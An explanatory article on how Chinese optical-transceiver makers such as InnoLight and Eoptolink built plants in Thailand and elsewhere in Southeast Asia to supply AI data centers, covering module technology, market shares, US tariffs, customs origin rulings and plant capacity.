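# How Chinese optical-transceiver makers moved production for AI data centers to Southeast Asia

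## What optical transceivers do in AI clusters, and who makes them

An optical transceiver, or optical module, is a plug-in device that converts electrical signals to light for an optical fiber, and light back to electrical signals. Each fiber link in a data center has one at each end, in the front of a network switch or in a server's network card. Large AI clusters need tens of thousands of them. Chinese companies make most of the world's supply, and the two largest, Zhongji InnoLight and Eoptolink, depend heavily on American buyers. From 2023, as US tariffs on Chinese goods rose, they built plants in Southeast Asia, mainly in Thailand. In 2026 the US government also considered an import ban that might depend on who owns a factory as well as where it is.

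The protection these companies can gain by moving production abroad depends partly on how hard they are to replace, which depends first on what their modules do.

### Why AI clusters use light

Training a large AI model splits one calculation across thousands of accelerators, the chips (mostly Nvidia's graphics processors) that do the arithmetic. The accelerators have to exchange partial results at every step, and an accelerator sits idle while it waits for data, so each one needs a network connection of hundreds of gigabits per second.

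Copper wire can carry such signals over short distances, but a signal weakens more the faster it alternates and the further it travels. Ethernet standards allow for about two meters of plain copper cable when each lane carries 100 gigabits per second, and about one meter at 200. TrendForce's *AI Interconnect Boom Drives Southeast Asia Outsourcing Expansion* (2026) says copper is nearing its limits in both signal quality and power use, and TechInsights' *China Zhongji InnoLight's Dual Surge* (2026) also cites heat.

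Inside a rack, most connections still run over copper, which is cheap and, in a plain cable, draws no power. Nvidia's rack-sized systems connect 72 accelerators through copper. Active electrical cables, which have built-in electronics to restore the signal, extend copper's reach by a few meters. Links between racks and across halls are longer than that. Two common optical standards reach about 500 meters and about two kilometers, according to a smaller Chinese module maker's draft prospectus on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong exchange's document site.

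### Through a module and back

A signal leaves the switch chip on several parallel electrical connections, or lanes. Each lane uses four voltage levels, so each pulse carries two bits, and a 100-gigabit lane sends about 53 billion pulses a second. At that speed, even the short trip across the circuit board blurs the pulses. The signal therefore first enters the module's digital signal processor (DSP), a chip that corrects the distortion, recovers the timing and sends out a clean copy. A driver circuit then amplifies the signal for the optical parts.

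Two designs for those parts compete. In the older one, each lane has an electro-absorption modulated laser (EML), which combines a laser and a modulator on one chip of indium phosphide, a semiconductor that emits light well. The laser shines steadily while the modulator absorbs more or less of the beam as the voltage changes. The newer design, silicon photonics, puts the modulators on a silicon chip and uses a separate steady laser whose beam can feed several lanes. This lets a maker use ordinary chip-making processes to integrate modulators, detectors and light channels, which were once separate parts, according to the draft prospectus on HKEXnews. Both designs produce a beam that switches among four levels of brightness.

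In the 500-meter standard, the light from each lane then travels through its own fiber. Over longer reaches, the module often gives each lane a slightly different wavelength and combines them on one fiber, which uses fewer fibers but needs extra parts to merge and separate the wavelengths. At the far end, a photodetector turns the light into a small current, an amplifier turns the current into a voltage, and a second DSP converts the voltage levels back into bits and passes them to the receiving chip. Each module sends and receives at the same time, so it contains both the transmitting and receiving parts.

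The speed in a module's name is the combined speed of its lanes. An 800G module can have eight lanes of 100 gigabits per second or four of 200, while eight lanes of 200 make 1.6T. The DSP uses a large share of a module's power, and I-Connect007's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* describes a push toward "linear" modules that do without it. Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026) forecasts that production of the next step, 3.2T, will begin in 2028.

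### How many modules a cluster needs

Suppose that every link is optical, that each module serves one port, and that the network has two tiers of switches. One link joins each accelerator to a lower-tier switch. "Non-blocking" means that all the accelerators can send at full speed at the same time, which requires every lower switch to have as much capacity going up as coming down. So each accelerator needs a second link, from the lower tier to the upper. Two links have four ends, and each end takes a module:

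modules = 2 links × 2 ends × number of accelerators

For 10,000 accelerators that makes 40,000 modules.

The number of ports per switch limits the size of a two-tier network. If each switch has *k* ports, a lower switch can serve *k*/2 accelerators and an upper switch can reach *k* lower ones, so the network can connect at most *k*²/2 accelerators. With 64-port switches, the limit is 2,048. Connecting 10,000 takes switches with at least 142 ports. An operator with smaller switches has to add a third tier, which raises the count to six modules per accelerator, or 60,000 in total.

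In practice, several choices reduce the number. Using copper cables between the accelerators and a switch in the same rack removes the two modules on each of those links and halves the total to 20,000. An operator can also accept some congestion and install half as many links between switches, which lowers the count to 30,000. Many 800G modules also serve two 400G ports each. If the accelerators' ports run at 400G, the cluster needs 10,000 single-port modules on the servers and 15,000 dual-port modules on the switches, or 25,000 in all. Co-packaged optics, which put the optical parts inside the switch chip's package, would eliminate the plug-in modules on the switch side.

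Even with these savings, the volumes are large. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026) reports that suppliers shipped more than 42 million data-center modules of 400G and above in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024, and forecasts almost 10 million 1.6T modules for 2026. ("Datacom" refers to links in and around data centers.) Lightwave's *Cignal AI says hyperscaler investment is "radically" reshaping the optical components market* reports nearly 20 million high-speed modules in a single quarter, most of them 800G. By the second quarter of 2026, 1.6T modules were also shipping in volume, though 800G still led growth, according to Cignal AI's *3Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways*.

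### InnoLight, Eoptolink and their American rivals

Zhongji InnoLight grew out of a motor maker and a separate transceiver business. The listed parent began in 1987 as a maker of washing-machine motors, according to The Wire China's *Company in the News Zhongji Innolight* (2026). Liu Sheng, an American-educated engineer, founded the transceiver business in 2008. Google's parent, Alphabet, invested in it through its CapitalG fund in 2016 but no longer holds a stake. The motor company bought the transceiver business in 2017, according to Caproasia's *China $173 Billion Communications Equipment Giant Zhongji Innolight Hong Kong Secondary Listing* (2026). Because of this history, sources disagree about where the company is based. Yicai's *China's Innolight Seeks USD8 Billion in Hong Kong's Largest Listing* places the parent in Longkou, in Shandong province, while Bangkokbiznews' *InnoLight ผู้นำ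 Optical Transceiver* (2026) places the transceiver business's headquarters in Suzhou, near Shanghai.

Zhongji Innolight's revenue rose 60% in 2025 to 38.24 billion yuan, according to Quartr's *Zhongji Innolight Co. (300308) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. The company passed that total by the middle of 2026, and its third-quarter report shows revenue of 69.55 billion yuan for the first nine months, up 178% on a year earlier. Third-quarter revenue was 27.77 billion yuan, which DIGITIMES's *Zhongji InnoLight revenue and profit more than double in 3Q26* (2026) converts to $4.17 billion.

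InnoLight's half-year report helps explain the growth. The company sold 18.99 million modules from January to June, up from 9.05 million a year earlier, for 41.36 billion yuan, according to *暴赚86亿元！CPO龙头中际旭创，Q3净利同比增长174%* (张, 2026). Average revenue per module rose by more than a third, from about 1,590 yuan to about 2,180, which fits a shift toward the faster types. Capacity nearly doubled, to 22.15 million modules for the half-year, and the factories used about 85% of it.

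Eoptolink Technology also dates from 2008 and is based in Chengdu, in southwestern China. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rose 93% to 31.85 billion yuan, according to company filings reported by the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 in *"易中天"前三季度营收超千亿* (2026). In the latest quarter, revenue of 10.94 billion yuan was 80% higher than a year before but 13% lower than in the previous quarter, and profit fell by 19% over the same three months. Eoptolink said in late October that it had ample orders and that 1.6T shipments would speed up.

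The main American rivals are Coherent, of Pennsylvania, and Lumentum, of California. Both make lasers as well as modules. TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026) ranks Lumentum as the leading supplier of indium phosphide lasers and estimates that demand exceeded what Lumentum could produce by about 30% in 2025. Lumentum had left the module business but returned by buying Cloud Light. Both American firms also sell lasers to their competitors InnoLight and Eoptolink.

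The gap in modules is fairly new. In 2022, InnoLight and Coherent each sold close to $1.4 billion of transceivers, according to LightCounting's *LightTrends Newsletter*. Cignal AI estimates that InnoLight sold $2.6 billion of datacom components in the first quarter of 2026 alone. According to TrendForce, the gap opened because American companies concentrated on costlier long-distance products and left much of the standardized, high-volume business to Chinese suppliers with lower costs.

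### Five ways to measure the market

Estimates of the Chinese share run from just over half to two-thirds, mostly because they measure different things. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) counts modules and the revenue from them. Cignal AI counts revenue from datacom components. TrendForce's *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026) estimates capacity. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) cites a ranking of suppliers by the research firm LightCounting. The Bamboo Works quotes another figure from InnoLight's prospectus for its July 2026 share sale in Hong Kong.

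| Source | Measure | Period | Chinese makers | InnoLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | Modules supplied | 2025 | Nearly two-thirds | Not given |
| Counterpoint Research | Datacom transceiver revenue | 2025 | About 60% | About 27% |
| Cignal AI | Datacom component revenue | First quarter of 2026 | About 60% | 34% |
| TrendForce | Contract manufacturing capacity (forecast) | 2026 | About 56% | 46% with Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group |
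| Xinhua, citing LightCounting | Supplier ranking and market share | Published June 2026 | Seven of the top ten; over 60% | Not given |
| The Bamboo Works, citing the prospectus | Global optical interconnect market | Published 2026 | Not given | 21.2% |

Counterpoint's page does not date its unit share, but *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (권, 2026) dates both of Counterpoint's Chinese totals to 2025. Together, the totals imply that the average Chinese module sold for about a quarter less than the average module from elsewhere. The gap could come from lower prices for the same product or from a larger proportion of slower modules.

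TrendForce's 56% is a forecast of Chinese makers' production capacity, not their sales. Although the title refers to China, the estimate covers Chinese companies, so it presumably includes their plants in Thailand. The table does not show how much of the world's supply comes from factories in China.

InnoLight's three market-share figures appear to differ because they cover different periods and markets. Cignal AI's totals for 2025, more than $5 billion out of more than $19 billion, give a share of about 26%, close to Counterpoint's 27%. The jump to 34% reflects InnoLight's growth in early 2026. The prospectus figure of 21.2% appears to cover a wider market, since dividing InnoLight's 2025 revenue by that share gives a total of at least $25 billion. Cignal AI's *Optical Component Revenue Reaches Nearly $25B in 2025* (2026) reports a similar total for all optical components, including telecom.

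Analysts disagree about which company is second. Counterpoint ranks Coherent second for 2025, with about 17% of revenue, ahead of Eoptolink, while Cignal AI ranks Eoptolink second and Coherent third. Both place Lumentum well behind, with Counterpoint putting its share at about 6%.

### Who buys the modules

InnoLight sells mostly outside China and depends on a few large customers. Sales outside China made up 90.58% of its revenue in 2025 and about 95% in the first half of 2026. The US market accounted for more than half of revenue in 2025, according to prospectus figures in China Money Network's *Chinese Optical Parts Maker Zhongji Innolight Seeks Record IPO in Hong Kong* (2026). The five largest customers bring in 75% of revenue, according to The Wire China. None of these figures is broken down by named customer. InnoLight has said publicly that it is taking part in a Google project for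 a new 2.4-terabit module, but that doesn't show how much Google spends.

The evidence for which companies buy these modules comes mostly from the press. Bangkokbiznews lists Google, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon's cloud arm as InnoLight customers, in a profile that followed the Thai prime minister's meeting with the company. China Daily's *Mainland's Innolight is said to confidentially file for $3b HK listing* (2026) also calls it an Nvidia supplier. Neither names Microsoft as a customer, but Counterpoint includes it among the cloud companies that a ban on Chinese transceivers would hurt. Microsoft therefore very probably buys Chinese modules, though this doesn't show which company makes them.

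The analyst firm Cignal AI estimates that over 60% of InnoLight's business is with US hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers. Counterpoint Research estimates that overseas buyers, mainly these hyperscalers, account for more than 90% of the leading Chinese makers' revenue from 800G and 1.6T modules. It also describes Eoptolink as deeply tied to American cloud companies.

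Nvidia is harder to classify because it both buys and sells modules. Cignal AI lists it with Eoptolink and Coherent among the suppliers catching up with InnoLight in 800G shipments. Nvidia relies on Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer with large plants in Thailand, for manufacturing. A supplier's "share of Nvidia's orders" might therefore cover only the finished modules Nvidia buys, or also those Fabrinet builds for it. It might even include modules that cloud companies buy themselves to connect Nvidia's chips, so estimates of this share are comparable only if they use the same definition.

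If, as published figures indicate, about 95% of InnoLight's revenue comes from abroad and over 60% comes from hyperscalers, then Nvidia and the remaining foreign customers together account for at most about a third. Direct sales to Nvidia therefore cannot exceed that share of InnoLight's revenue. These sources do not show how much Nvidia relies on InnoLight, because neither InnoLight's disclosures nor the Cignal AI and Counterpoint estimates break down Nvidia's orders by supplier.

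Buyers have begun to spread their orders across more suppliers because no single maker can fill them. Cloud builders that used to rely on two or three module suppliers are moving to between five and seven, according to LightCounting research in IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* (2026). Each new supplier has to pass the customer's tests before it can ship.

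## Tariffs and the first plants in Southeast Asia, 2018 to 2025

US tariffs on Chinese goods gave American buyers a reason to care where their suppliers made modules, even if those suppliers were hard to replace. The tariff rate depends on the country where a module is made, regardless of who owns the factory.

### The 25% duty

The first Trump administration imposed the Section 301 tariffs in four rounds in 2018 and 2019 (Great Lakes Customs Law, *USTR Extends Section 301 Exclusions to November 9, 2026*, 2025). They are named after a section of the Trade Act of 1974 that lets the US retaliate against trade practices it considers unfair, in this case China's treatment of foreign technology and intellectual property.

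Transceivers had entered the US free of duty before the 2018 tariffs. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of optical transceivers from China* (August 2018) placed two modules, of 10 and 100 gigabits per second, under customs subheading 8517.62, which covers machines that receive, convert and transmit data. The third round of tariffs covered transceivers at 10% from September 24, 2018, and at 25% from May 10, 2019.

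The 25% duty still applies to Chinese-origin transceivers, according to VentureOutsource.com's *Optical transceiver sourcing and tariff exposure*, an undated consultancy guide. In its example, a data center buys 60,000 modules at an average of $300, and the duty adds $4.5 million to the $18 million purchase. The guide also says that factories outside China had too little capacity to replace Chinese supply, and that their higher prices could cancel most of the saving. A Chinese maker with its own plant in Thailand could avoid both the capacity shortage and the higher prices.

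The US Trade Representative's office has excluded some Chinese products from the Section 301 tariffs. Each exclusion covers any import that fits a written description, whoever makes it, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Officials extended the remaining 178 exclusions in November 2026, through January 9, 2027, according to the updates listed with Walczyk's *USTR Extends Certain Exclusions from China Section 301 Tariffs* (2025). Probably none of them covers ordinary data-center transceivers. Importers were still asking customs in 2026 whether particular modules counted as Chinese under Section 301, which would matter much less if an exclusion applied.

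Nvidia's contract manufacturer Fabrinet was already in Thailand and stood to gain as customers looked for production outside China. But customers first had to rework their manufacturing plans and product specifications, and the disruption hurt Fabrinet in the short run.

### The first plants

InnoLight says on its website that its high-volume Thai plant dates from 2019. Ligent Technologies, a smaller Chinese maker that applied to list in Hong Kong in 2026, also began production in Thailand in 2019. Another small maker, from Wuhan, set up companies in Singapore and Malaysia in 2021 and opened a factory in Penang, Malaysia, in 2022. Eoptolink's Thai plant followed in 2023.

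The first moves came in the year the duty reached 25%, before the AI boom. The large expansion began in 2023, when the rate had not changed for four years, so the tariff alone can't explain the timing. The most likely explanation is that the same rate had come to cost much more, because AI clusters needed far more modules, and faster ones. The 25% duty on an 800G module is several times the duty on a 100G one.

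An early founding date is also weak evidence of what a plant could do. Eoptolink's first known arrangement in Thailand covered only the last steps of production, and US customs decided those steps were not enough.

### What makes a module Thai

For the Section 301 tariffs, a product counts as coming from the last country where it went through a "substantial transformation", meaning work that turned it into an article with a new name, character or use. Customs officials look at all the circumstances, including where the parts come from, how complex the work is, how much value it adds, and sometimes where the design was done. The test sets no fixed percentage of local content, so a company that wants certainty asks for a ruling in advance.

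Eoptolink asked in November 2023, about its own modules from 100G to 800G. The arrangement it described, set out in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Country of Origin; Optical Transceivers* (2025), had four manufacturing steps in China:

1. Machines soldered the chips and other components to the circuit board.
2. Workers attached the laser and detector assemblies and wired them to the board.
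3. They fitted the board and optics into the housing, which made a "blank" transceiver.
4. They put the blank through ten cycles between −40 and 85 degrees Celsius to find weak joints.

The blanks then went to Thailand. Staff there loaded firmware (the software that runs the device), tuned the laser and the signal processor, ran each module at high temperature for 12 to 24 hours, tested it and packed it.

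Eoptolink argued that programming the modules in Thailand made them Thai products. It cited a 1982 court decision about memory chips that had no function until programmed. Customs ruled in February 2025 that the modules were Chinese. They were already transceivers when they reached Thailand, so their name did not change, and their purpose was fixed before they left China. Eoptolink also had not shown that the firmware physically altered the modules, as programming had altered the memory chips. Customs distinguished the case from a 2016 ruling in which American software had made a transceiver American. That software took many years and significant cost to develop, while Eoptolink's took at least two engineers about four to six months.

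Accelink, another Chinese maker, had received the opposite answer six weeks earlier for an 800G module. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The country of origin of transceiver modules* (2025) describes how the module was made. A Thai factory soldered about 560 components to the main circuit board, including the American-made DSP, the most expensive part. Workers in China then attached and aligned the laser, lenses, detectors and fibers, and the board returned to Thailand for its cooling parts, housing, software, tuning and tests. Customs decided that the main board gave the module its character and that adding the optics in China did not change this. The module was therefore Thai, and the Section 301 duty did not apply.

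In two 2026 rulings, U.S. Customs and Border Protection assigned optical modules a country of origin that matched their main board rather than their optics. One ruling treated modules with a Chinese main board and Taiwanese optics as Chinese. *The country of origin of optical communication modules* treated modules with a Taiwanese main board and Chinese optics as Taiwanese.

Assembly of the main circuit board is therefore the step that most clearly has to take place in Thailand. A maker can attach Chinese optics in China and the module can still count as Thai, at least if the maker also finishes it in Thailand, as Accelink did. Firmware and testing alone are not enough. However, each ruling covers only the facts the importer described, and customs can check those facts against what the factory does. Eoptolink's loss also applies only to the arrangement in its request, so a module whose board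 it assembles in Thailand would be a different case.

### The tariffs of 2025

In his second term, President Trump used a 1977 emergency-powers law to add tariffs on top of the Section 301 tariffs. He tied the first, a 10% duty on Chinese goods, to the fentanyl trade. It took effect on February 4, 2025, and he doubled it to 20% on March 4.

On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most countries, including 34% for China, 36% for Thailand, 24% for Malaysia and 46% for Vietnam. This looked like a serious setback for Chinese companies that had moved to Thailand to avoid a 25% duty, because the new rate on Thai goods was slightly higher than the new rate on Chinese ones. A week later he suspended the higher rates for every country except China, leaving the others at 10%. After Beijing retaliated, the reciprocal rate on Chinese goods reached 125%. Together with the fentanyl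 and Section 301 duties, that would have brought the total tariff on a Chinese transceiver to 170%.

A presidential memorandum of April 11, 2025, exempted optical transceivers and other electronics from the reciprocal tariffs, retroactive to April 5. It listed the exempt products by customs code, including 8517.62, the code that had made transceivers subject to the 2018 tariffs. The exemption covered transceivers from both China and Thailand, but importers still owed 45% on Chinese modules, which combined the older 25% tariff and the 20% fentanyl duty.

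A truce in May cut China's reciprocal rate to 10%, and an order of July 31 set the rate at 19% for Thailand and Malaysia and 20% for Vietnam from August 7. These changes did not affect transceivers, which remained exempt. The total duty on a Chinese module fell to 35% on November 10, when the United States cut the fentanyl duty to 10%.

The July order also set a 40% duty on goods that customs found to have been transshipped, meaning sent through another country to evade the tariffs. It gave no detailed test for distinguishing transshipment from real manufacturing. The 40% duty replaced the reciprocal rate, so it probably did not apply to products exempt from that rate. The importer of a Chinese module falsely declared as Thai would still owe the duties on Chinese goods and could face penalties, so the origin rules mattered more to transceiver makers than the 40% duty did.

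On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency-powers law does not authorize tariffs. The decision removed the legal basis for the fentanyl, reciprocal and transshipment duties but left in place the original Section 301 tariffs, which rest on separate authority. The president replaced the invalidated duties with a temporary import surcharge under another section of the Trade Act of 1974, which limits such a surcharge to 150 days unless Congress extends it. The 150 days ended in July. In March 2026, the Trade Representative's office opened new Section 301 investigations into 16 economies, including China, Thailand, Malaysia and Vietnam, as a possible basis for further duties.

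### The duty on a $1,000 module

Apart from small processing fees, the importer of a module with a customs value of $1,000 pays only the added tariffs, because the normal duty is zero.

| Date of import | Made in China | Made in Thailand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | $250 | $0 | $250 |
| July 2025 | $450 | $0 | $450 |
| Late 2026, original Section 301 duty only | $250 | $0 | $250 |

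The Chinese figure for July 2025 combines the 25% Section 301 duty with the 20% fentanyl duty. Without the April exemption, the duty that month would have been $550 on the Chinese module and $100 on the Thai one. The Thai duty would have risen to $190 on August 7. The exemption saved $100 on the Chinese module both before and after that date, so from August 7 it saved more on the Thai module.

The figures for late 2026 exclude any duties that result from the new investigations. A duty at the same rate on both countries would raise both bills and leave the difference at $250, while a duty on Thailand alone would narrow the difference.

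A Thai plant therefore saved the importer the most duty between March and November 2025, and the saving has since fallen back to its 2019 level. This saving doesn't account for differences in production costs. If a module costs $50 more to build in Thailand, the net advantage in late 2026 is $200, and the buyer and the maker must still agree on who keeps it.

### How the companies explained the move

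On its website, InnoLight describes the Thai plant as a way to supply customers worldwide in high volume at a competitive cost. The company was more specific in a conference call for investors on Sunday, April 6, 2025, four days after the reciprocal tariffs were announced and before the exemption.

According to InnoLight's record of the call, its board secretary, Wang Jun, said the company could now make modules entirely in Thailand and ship them from there, and that foreign customers had not changed their orders or asked for new terms. When an investor asked who would pay the high tariff that Thai goods then seemed to face, Wang said the company and its customers were waiting for clearer rules. InnoLight was also working out what share of a module's value might qualify for an exemption. The exemption was probably a provision in the April 2 order that spared a product's American content if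 it made up at least a fifth of the product's value. The DSPs and some of the lasers in Chinese companies' modules come from American suppliers.

On the same call, an investor asked whether China's newly announced 34% retaliatory tariff on American goods would raise the cost of imported chips. Wang replied that suppliers could ship them directly to Thailand. A module built there could avoid Chinese duties on its American parts as well as American duties on the finished product.

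Besides manufacturing in Thailand, InnoLight reduces its US tariff costs by shipping modules to places outside the US when customers want them there, since no US duty is due on delivery. Wang said the share going to such places had grown sharply in 2024 and would probably grow further. Even so, the US share of revenue rose from 57.3% in 2025 to 61.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the draft prospectus cited in DealStreetAsia's *China's Zhongji Innolight moves closer to HK listing*.

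It is plausible that customers asked for the move, since American buyers generally bear the duty in the end, through the price or directly as importers. But in its statements InnoLight refers only to customers' needs in general and names no buyer that made Thai production a condition of its orders. The Wuhan company with the Penang plant similarly cites quick delivery, a more resilient supply chain and the ability to respond to changes in trade policy. A company would give investors these reasons in any case, so they are weaker evidence than the money it commits.

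In November 2025, InnoLight approved its part in a $517 million capital increase for TeraHop Pte. Ltd., according to FilingReader's *Zhongji Innolight boosts global strategy with subsidiary incentives, capital injection* (2025). The Wire China describes TeraHop as the group's overseas operating entity, and the Thai subsidiary uses the same name. The capital increase was larger than TeraHop's existing book equity of roughly $460 million. A valuation prepared for the deal put TeraHop at $3.8 billion, about eight times that equity. The fentanyl duty had already fallen by half by then, so InnoLight was still investing abroad as the tariff advantage shrank.

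### Export controls were a different matter

US export controls on chips, which some accounts give as the reason for the move, neither tax nor block transceivers sold to American data centers. They apply to exports from the US and its suppliers. The controls, introduced in October 2022 and tightened a year later, restrict sales to China of advanced AI processors, computers that contain them, and some of the equipment used to make advanced chips.

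The U.S. export controls also do not limit ordinary data-center transceivers. Their thresholds for processors are based on computing power and are not aimed at chips like the DSP in a transceiver module. InnoLight could still buy American chips in April 2025, and on the investor call it worried about their cost.

Moving to Thailand would also have been a poor way to escape the export controls. Since the 2023 revision, the license requirement for the most advanced AI chips has covered the foreign operations of companies headquartered in China, including any Thai subsidiaries. Tariffs, by contrast, depend on where the factory is, so companies can avoid them by moving production.

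US export controls may also have indirectly encouraged Chinese transceiver makers to build plants in Thailand. The controls kept Nvidia's best processors out of China, which helped concentrate the largest AI clusters, and demand for the fastest modules, in the US and other markets outside China. That made access to American buyers more valuable to the Chinese companies and strengthened the case for a Thai plant.

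## What the Southeast Asian plants make and depend on in 2026

### InnoLight in Saraburi and Ayutthaya

By July 2026, InnoLight employed more than 12,000 people in Thailand and planned to have 20,000 by December. Its Thai subsidiary, TeraHop, is its largest production base outside China. Thailand's Board of Investment (BOI), which approves projects for tax and other incentives, had backed three TeraHop projects worth 35.8 billion baht, according to Bangkokbiznews. That is about $1.2 billion at the newspaper's rate of 30 baht to the dollar.

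InnoLight's existing plant is in Saraburi, northeast of Bangkok. A second, in neighboring Ayutthaya, was due to open in late 2026, but as of early December there appear to be no public reports that it has opened. The company plans to start building a third plant, also in Saraburi, in 2027 for about 10 billion baht.

A new building doesn't add to shipments right away. Cloud companies usually certify the supplier, inspect the site and approve each product before they buy modules, according to Zhongji InnoLight's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

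The Thai operation mostly does manufacturing. About one in eight employees is an engineer, and only about 200 people work in research and development. InnoLight is funding optoelectronics courses and scholarships at Thai universities, which may slowly raise those numbers.

InnoLight has the money to add capacity. Its July share sale in Hong Kong raised $6.74 billion after costs, according to The Bamboo Works' *IPO fundraising leader Zhongji Innolight stumbles in trading debut*. Yicai reported that the prospectus set aside 30% for module capacity worldwide. That is about $2 billion, or six times the budget for the third Thai plant, though some of it may go to factories in China.

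### The forecast of $8 billion in exports

InnoLight expects TeraHop to export $8 billion of goods in 2026 and to become Thailand's largest exporter. The export figure needs checking, because Bangkokbiznews also gives $8 billion as InnoLight's revenue for the previous year, but the company's reported revenue for 2025 was 38.24 billion yuan, a little over $5 billion.

The forecast of $8 billion in Thai exports looks possible given InnoLight's likely revenue for 2026. The company took in 69.55 billion yuan in the first nine months and will reach about 97 billion for the year if the fourth quarter matches the third. Gao, Wang and Chen (2026), analysts at Huatai Securities, forecast 110 billion in April. At roughly 6.8 yuan to the dollar, those totals are $14 billion and $16 billion, so the Thai exports would equal about half of revenue. American buyers accounted for over 60% of revenue in the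 first quarter, which is consistent with InnoLight serving much of its US business from Thailand. The comparison is rough because TeraHop may sell to another InnoLight company for less than the final customer pays.

The $8 billion figure is also consistent with InnoLight's production capacity, provided that Thailand has more than half of that capacity. The company's average module brought in about 2,180 yuan ($320) in the first half of 2026. At that price, $8 billion a year would require 25 million modules, and InnoLight's factories in all countries could make about 44 million a year at their first-half pace. The Thai plant would need to make fewer if it concentrates on faster, more expensive modules.

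Thai trade data can't confirm that TeraHop ranks first, because they classify goods by product rather than exporter, and transceivers share a customs heading with routers and switches. Thailand exported about $300 billion of goods in 2024, so $8 billion would be less than 3% of the total.

### Eoptolink in Chonburi, and Citi's 88%

Eoptolink's plant is in Chonburi, an industrial province southeast of Bangkok. *China Optical Communications Deep Dive* (404kresearch, 2026) reports that the first phase opened in 2023 and the second began operating in early 2025. Yicai reported that in September 2026 the company told investors it was still enlarging the plant to meet orders and that shipments of 1.6T modules were rising. The company didn't give the plant's output of 800G or 1.6T modules. Eoptolink's total revenue fell 13% that quarter, so the expansion had not yet increased sales.

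The bank Citi estimates that 88.4% of Eoptolink's business is overseas, compared with 30.3% for Dongshan Precision and 0.3% for TFC Optical. 404kresearch, which relays the estimate, describes these figures as "overseas capacity or operating exposure", though they have circulated as shares of factory capacity. Capacity is the number of modules a plant could build in a year, while operating exposure might include the assets of foreign subsidiaries or the sales they book. The estimate is not just a measure of foreign sales, since Eoptolink made 96.16% of its 2025 revenue outside China, not 88.4%.

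Even if 88.4% is a share of capacity, it may overstate how much of the work Eoptolink does in Thailand. Under the arrangement Eoptolink described to US customs in 2023, workers in China built the modules, and staff in Thailand loaded software and tested them. A count of modules leaving the Thai plant would include all of these. If Eoptolink has since moved circuit-board assembly to Chonburi, the figure would be a much better measure of the work done in Thailand.

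Most of Dongshan's 30.3% probably comes from businesses other than transceivers, which include circuit boards and car parts. Its module business, Source Photonics, joined its accounts only in October 2025 and contributed 3.58% of that year's revenue. Source Photonics was still building its Thai base in June 2026, according to LEDinside's *Source Photonics to Expand Optical Chip and Module Production* (2026).

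TFC Optical sells module makers passive components, such as lenses and fiber connectors, and optical engines, the assemblies that hold a module's lasers and detectors. In July 2026 one of its Thai buildings was making passive components, and a second was ready for use. TFC's 0.3% may be out of date, or the Thai output may be worth little so far.

### The smaller plants

Several smaller makers have followed InnoLight and Eoptolink into the region. Linktel Technologies, of Wuhan, has moved its Penang plant from 400G modules toward 800G and 1.6T, and began building a second phase in 2025. In August 2026 it said it would invest a further $150 million in Malaysia, even though its first-half profit had fallen sharply, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Linktel Tech to Invest USD150 Million to Boost Optical Module Capacity* (2026). Cambridge Industries Group, of Shanghai, also has a plant in Malaysia.

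In Vietnam, the main project belongs to Universal Scientific Industrial, or USI. Its shares trade in Shanghai, but Taiwan's ASE Technology Holding, the world's largest chip-packaging company, owns most of them. USI plans to equip its factory in Hai Phong to make 100,000 modules a month for the North American market, with optical engines, assembly and final tests on one site (USI, 2025). The factory opened in 2021 and has mostly made smartwatch components. USI has also signed a preliminary agreement to buy land for a second Vietnamese plant.

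InnoLight, the market leader, sold about 3.2 million modules a month in the first half of 2026, including slower types. USI's full target for Hai Phong is about 3% of that.

Taiwanese contract manufacturers are expanding too. FIC Global, which makes optical products in Malaysia and China, says demand is three to four times what it can supply (Lee, 2026, *FICG eyes 4x optical communications capacity by 2027*).

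| Country | Company | Site | Product | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Ligent | Not given | Optical modules | Operating since 2019; new plant planned |
| Thailand | Source Photonics (Dongshan Precision) | Not given | Not given | Under construction in June 2026 |
| Thailand | TFC Optical | Not given | Passive parts; optical assemblies with lasers | Passive parts in production; laser assemblies at small scale in July 2026 |
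| Malaysia | Linktel | Penang | 400G, 800G and 1.6T modules | Operating since 2022; expanding |
| Malaysia | FIC Global (Taiwan) | Johor | Optical communications products | Expanding in October 2026 |
| Vietnam | USI (majority-owned by ASE of Taiwan) | Hai Phong | 800G and 1.6T modules | Expansion announced in December 2025 |

### Whether production moved or was added

Across the industry, the Southeast Asian plants have mostly supplemented production in China rather than replaced it. TrendForce projects that world shipments of optical transceivers will grow from 26.5 million in 2023 to over 92 million in 2026. In a market growing that fast, a company can open a plant abroad without closing one in China.

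The smaller makers are expanding in both China and Southeast Asia. In 2025, Linktel opened a new campus in Wuhan and started on the second phase in Penang. Dongshan announced in June 2026 that Source Photonics would spend $1.2 billion on laser chips and modules in Changzhou, in eastern China, and other locations. Earlier that month, it had announced another module plant in Suzhou.

InnoLight's published capacity figures don't separate China from Thailand, but its sales allow a rough estimate. The company shipped about 7.5 million modules in 2023 and 21.1 million in 2025, according to The Bamboo Works. It sold 19 million in the first half of 2026, so it should sell at least 38 million over the full year. If 25 million of those come from Thailand, as the export forecast and average price imply, 13 million come from China, well above the 7.5 million that all of InnoLight's plants made in 2023.

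The estimate depends on TeraHop's export prices. Chinese output would be below the 2023 total only if the average Thai module was exported for less than about $260. The average could be that low if TeraHop sells cheaply to its parent, but a high proportion of 800G and 1.6T modules would raise it.

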